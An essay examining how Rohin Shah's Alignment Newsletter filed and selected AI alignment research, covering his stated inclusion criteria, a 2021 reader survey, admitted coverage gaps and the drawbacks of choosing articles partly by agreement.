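In issue 94, the post on why scientists share their results appears under "Forecasting". The post is relevant to how soon powerful AI might arrive, because secrecy about new capabilities could slow progress. But Shah's opinion is about the incentives of academia and industry and how one might change them, which is much closer to "AI strategy and policy".

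In Issue 173, Shah put a paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues in "Problems" under "Technical AI alignment", although he noted in the summary that it doesn't cover alignment risks. The paper lists risks from language models, including discrimination, leaks of private information and misinformation. The old heading "Near-term concerns" would have suited it better.

Shah seems to have classified some papers by what they might be useful for and others by their methods. Zhangjie Cao, Minae Kwon and colleagues studied why a robot trained for one task can fail to learn a related one. If a robot passes a person on the right, small adjustments to its path can't move it to the left without sending it through the person. They remove the collision penalty in simulation, let the robot learn to cross over, and then gradually restore the penalty. Shah filed this under "Learning human intent", presumably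 because someone might want to correct a robot in this way. Yet he put the paper on robots that imitate animals under "Reinforcement learning", although imitation is also one of the main ways to teach a machine what a person wants.

None of this matters much to someone reading a single issue, but it makes the categories an unreliable way to find everything on a subject. In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, Shah also suggested searching the spreadsheet for words related to an idea. A search for "scaling laws" can find the Hex paper wherever he filed it, provided the reader knows the term. Ozzie Gooen later built *AI Safety Papers*, an app for exploring a separate database of AI safety work. Shah believed it contained every article in the newsletter up to a certain date, with the summaries, and told readers they might prefer it for searching past issues.

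## What counted as worth covering

A search of the spreadsheet could find only work that Shah had chosen to include. In issue 149 he explained how he chose, because a couple of people had asked in a reader survey and his practice had drifted since 2018. He described the explanation as an account of how he currently made decisions, which might change, and not as a policy he was committing to.

### The conditions in issue 149

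Shah generally tried to summarise only "high quality" articles. By this he meant articles that met two conditions:

- The article presented something conceptually new that he hadn't already sent out in the newsletter.
- There was decent evidence to convince him that the new thing was true, useful or worth considering.

He also looked for a plausible way in which the new knowledge might be useful to an alignment researcher.

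Because of the "or" in the second condition, an article could qualify without persuading Shah that its main claim was true, if he thought the claim deserved consideration. He could therefore cover, and even highlight, work he disagreed with.

The novelty condition excluded some good research, such as successful replications of results Shah already trusted. The evidence in such a paper is strong and the subject may be highly relevant, but it contains no new idea. Shah wrote that he could imagine sending out a replication if he hadn't been confident of the original result, but that he usually wouldn't. This suits readers who want new ideas, but someone who followed the newsletter for years would hear about many results when they first appeared and seldom learn which of them had held up.

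In April 2018, Shah highlighted Matthew Rahtz's account of reproducing a paper. The paper was "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" by Paul Christiano and colleagues, according to a newsletter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Shah recommended the account because it showed what such research is like in practice. That was new to his readers whether or not the original result held, so the highlight was not really an exception.

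Shah also applied the conditions to parts of a document. Issue 162 covers a report of more than 150 pages by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues on foundation models, which are large models that developers train once and then adapt to many tasks. Shah summarised part of the introduction and listed some points that interested him. He left out the rest because it was long and much of it wasn't very relevant to alignment. He mentioned the report's review of AI safety but suspected it would contain little new to his readers.

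### How Shah judged relevance

In 2018, Shah thought a fairly small set of subfields was especially relevant, above all reward learning, in which an AI system works out what people want from their behaviour or feedback. He tried to cover most of the high-quality work in those subfields. As he learned more, he became excited about many others and could not keep up with them all. By 2021 he relied much more on quick, intuitive judgements of how exciting a paper was likely to be, and many good and relevant articles never got a summary.

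In the comments on *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, he estimated that he could decide in about five minutes, with fairly high accuracy, whether he wanted to include something. Reading and summarising it took most of the time. He meant accuracy about his own preferences, though, and he would rarely have discovered that a paper he passed over was better than it looked.

Shah gave himself less discretion over work directly about alignment, and in 2021 he still tried to cover almost every new high-quality paper or post on it. Christiano's proposal to set aside sudden catastrophes, covered in Issue 149, is about alignment itself, so Shah would have wanted to include it in any case. He could easily have left out another paper in that issue, Andrew Jones's study of how performance at the board game Hex grows with computing power.

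Shah covered progress in general machine learning because he thought a good model of how AI develops should be very useful for alignment research. In *The Alignment Newsletter #3*, Shah (2018) included DAWNBench, a collection of figures on the time and money it takes to train and run common models, and recommended skimming it to get a sense of the numbers. The argument is reasonable, but it excludes very little, because almost any notable advance in machine learning is evidence about how AI develops. Shah must therefore have chosen items mostly according to his taste and the time he had.

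### What readers said they valued

Shah posted the main results of the 2021 survey in a comment under issue 149. Respondents rated each part of the newsletter on a scale from "Useless" to "This is amazing!", which he converted to numbers from 1 to 5:

| Part of the newsletter | Average rating |
|---|---:|
| Long summaries (a whole issue on one topic) | 3.88 |
| Source of interesting things to read | 3.91 |
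| Opinions | 3.95 |
| Highlights | 4.02 |
| Regular summaries | 4.27 |
| Newsletter overall | 4.47 |

The newsletter as a whole scored higher than any of its parts. Shah thought this was because different people valued different parts, and one or two good ones were enough to make somebody subscribe. He was surprised that the long summaries scored lowest, because readers had told him, without prompting, that they especially liked them. He expected to write somewhat fewer. He would still give a whole issue to something like biological anchors, but might write something shorter on infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how an agent can reason about a world too complicated for it to model fully, even though the subject is hard to explain briefly.

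In the written answers, by far the most common comment was that the newsletter helped people keep up with the field, especially with articles that weren't on the Alignment Forum. One or two people asked for links to interesting papers that Shah had no time to summarise. He had included such links in the early issues, but stopped because nobody seemed to click on them. A commenter suggested listing the papers as a "request for summaries" and publishing any good summaries that readers sent in, which Shah thought might be worth trying.

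The small sample leaned towards people in the field, so the survey is weak evidence about what newcomers wanted.

### Finding the papers

Shah had trouble finding the articles these readers most wanted help with. Posts on the Alignment Forum all appeared in one place, but he had to look for academic papers through other newsletters, blogs, Twitter and Arxiv Sanity. In April 2019 he reported in *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* that Arxiv Sanity, which had been his main source of academic work, was "basically not working any more", and he didn't know why. Twitter had got worse too, possibly because it had learned to show him attention-grabbing posts, although he tried not to click on them.

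Shah asked readers for suggestions on finding papers. One proposed making a Twitter list of people who often share relevant papers and reading it in chronological order. Another pointed out that Google Scholar recommends new papers on its homepage. If he still had trouble, Shah thought he might summarise academic papers that interested him, whatever their date.

Each of these could have narrowed the newsletter's coverage. A Twitter list only turns up what the people on it notice, and the papers that already interest one person are a poor guide to what he is missing. Relying more on the Alignment Forum would have brought in more posts by people close to Shah's community and fewer papers by academics outside it. Shah didn't return to the problem in his 2021 retrospective, so it isn't clear whether any of this happened.

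### Gaps that Shah admitted

Shah often left out good work on agent foundations because he found it hard to understand. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, give some idea of how much this could matter. They used a language model and a clustering algorithm to sort 3,201 papers and Alignment Forum posts into five groups, based on how similar their titles and abstracts were. The largest group, which they labelled "alignment foundations", had 988 articles, just under a third of the total.

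That figure probably overstates the gap, because the group covers conceptual work in general, which is broader than agent foundations, and a few people wrote much of it. Stuart Armstrong alone wrote 154 of the articles. Shah did cover agent foundations. The index of issues, *Alignment Newsletter*, shows that he led issue 127 with Cartesian frames and issue 163 with finite factored sets, another mathematical framework by the same researcher. The gap was mainly in the ordinary entries. The issues of 16 and 23 April 2018 together list four items under "Agent foundations", all by title only.

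Work from before 2018 was missing because the newsletter reported what had just come out. A commenter suggested that when the newsletter covered a new paper, it could also summarise the state of the paper's topic, as papers do in their literature reviews. Shah replied that he had recently started doing this occasionally. These summaries would have helped cover older ideas that were still in use, but not those that nobody was writing about any more.

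Shah also didn't follow some fields. In the preamble to his *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, he wrote that he had barely touched on interpretability, uncertainty estimation, adversarial examples or assured autonomy (guaranteeing that autonomous machines behave safely). He also left out, or only briefly linked to, papers that mainly improved a score on some metric. He considered them important, but there was little to say about them in a review except that the score had improved. Even so, he linked to over 300 of the around 500 articles he had to select from.

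The newsletter covered some of these fields better than the review did. Dan Hendrycks covered robustness and uncertainty for it, and issue 62 led with a paper on the causes of adversarial examples. Several later issues led with interpretability, including issue 147, titled "An overview of the interpretability landscape".

### From overview to selection

Shah initially covered a wide range of topics. The issue of 23 April 2018 has 21 items, including an analogy between AI alignment and legal contracts, attacks on medical image classifiers, new tools for probabilistic programming, and an essay by Michael Jordan arguing that excitement about human-like AI distracts from more useful work. But Shah lists nine of the items by title only, and for another he refers the reader to Import AI.

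A year later there was much more to cover, partly because the Alignment Forum had launched. Shah expected to summarise a shrinking share of it, though he intended to keep adding links to the database. When a commenter suggested that editing the newsletter could become a full-time job, he replied that this would roughly double its length, and people already didn't read all of it. He thought a full-time researcher like him did more good by doing research than by summarising other people's.

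Shah called for contributors in August 2019, hoping to clear his backlog of more than 100 articles and bring in a wider range of opinions. Contributors could choose which articles to write about, so they would bring different interests too. As their contributions tapered off, Shah did most of the choosing again.

His own views had settled by then. In 2021 he wrote that he had become more opinionated about what alignment researchers needed to know, and was in effect choosing articles partly by how well they agreed with his understanding of alignment. He dated the change to shortly after the first retrospective. He still felt good about what he had said in an August 2019 conversation, but doubted that in 2019 he would have endorsed a similar conversation from a year earlier.

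The conversation was probably AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. In it, Shah put the chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people at very roughly 90%, even without extra effort from longtermists, who prioritize the long-term future. He thought this partly because AI would probably develop gradually enough for researchers to notice and fix problems. Someone who expected a sudden catastrophe would probably have chosen different papers for the newsletter.

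### The case against choosing by agreement

One objection is that such a filter makes the field look more like Shah's picture of it than it really is. Shah conceded much of this, saying that other researchers would probably choose quite a different set of articles, especially academic ones, and that the newsletter was no longer as good an overview as it had been, though he still thought it was pretty good.

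The newsletter did include disagreement. In issue 162, Shah summarised Jasmine Wang's post about a dispute over whether to publish research on making bird flu transmissible between ferrets. He found the lessons she drew for AI plausible, but rejected her conclusion that the AI community should set up its own review body instead of relying on one led by a state. He thought a community-run body would be much worse at binding companies. Issue 171 was about disagreements between optimists and pessimists about alignment. He seems to have selected more for agreement about which questions matter than for agreement about the answers. This is milder than screening out opponents, but harder for readers to notice.

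Shah wrote in issue 149 that his summaries usually left out claims he thought were wrong, unless they were central to the article. When he kept such a claim, he typically explained his disagreement in the opinion. He often let authors comment before publication, and they were usually happy with the summary apart from some specific points. But an author might be content with a summary that left out a minor claim, and readers could not tell from the summary that anything was missing.

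This matters most for newcomers. Shah said one benefit of the newsletter was that it helped them learn without a mentor, and one commenter in 2019 thought the newsletter might be the main source of academic alignment research for a sizable share of subscribers. Most of the replies Shah could make to the objection don't work for a newcomer who read nothing else.

He had told readers about the filter in a retrospective and in issue 149. But a few months later, issue 162 still opened with a promise of "recent content relevant to AI alignment around the world", so a new subscriber would have had no reason to suspect a filter.

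Readers could also look for research in two databases. The newsletter's own was a limited remedy, because its summaries reflected the same choices. A better one was the independent database that Riedel and Deibel released in December 2020. They aimed for nearly complete coverage of formal research from safety organisations since 2016, about 360 items, and did not select items by quality. Shah recommended it in a planned entry as a different view of the field from the one he usually saw. Its coverage of blog posts was less complete, however, and Kirchner and colleagues found that theoretical work tends to appear on the Alignment Forum.

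Shah's remaining reply was that leaving a paper out was not a verdict on it. He told readers not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of people's work, even if they deferred to him completely, because he was often wrong about how important something was by his own standards. This caveat applies to newcomers too, whatever else they read. It protects authors from an unfair inference about their work, but it doesn't help a newcomer learn that a whole line of research exists, which the bare titles of April 2018 at least did.
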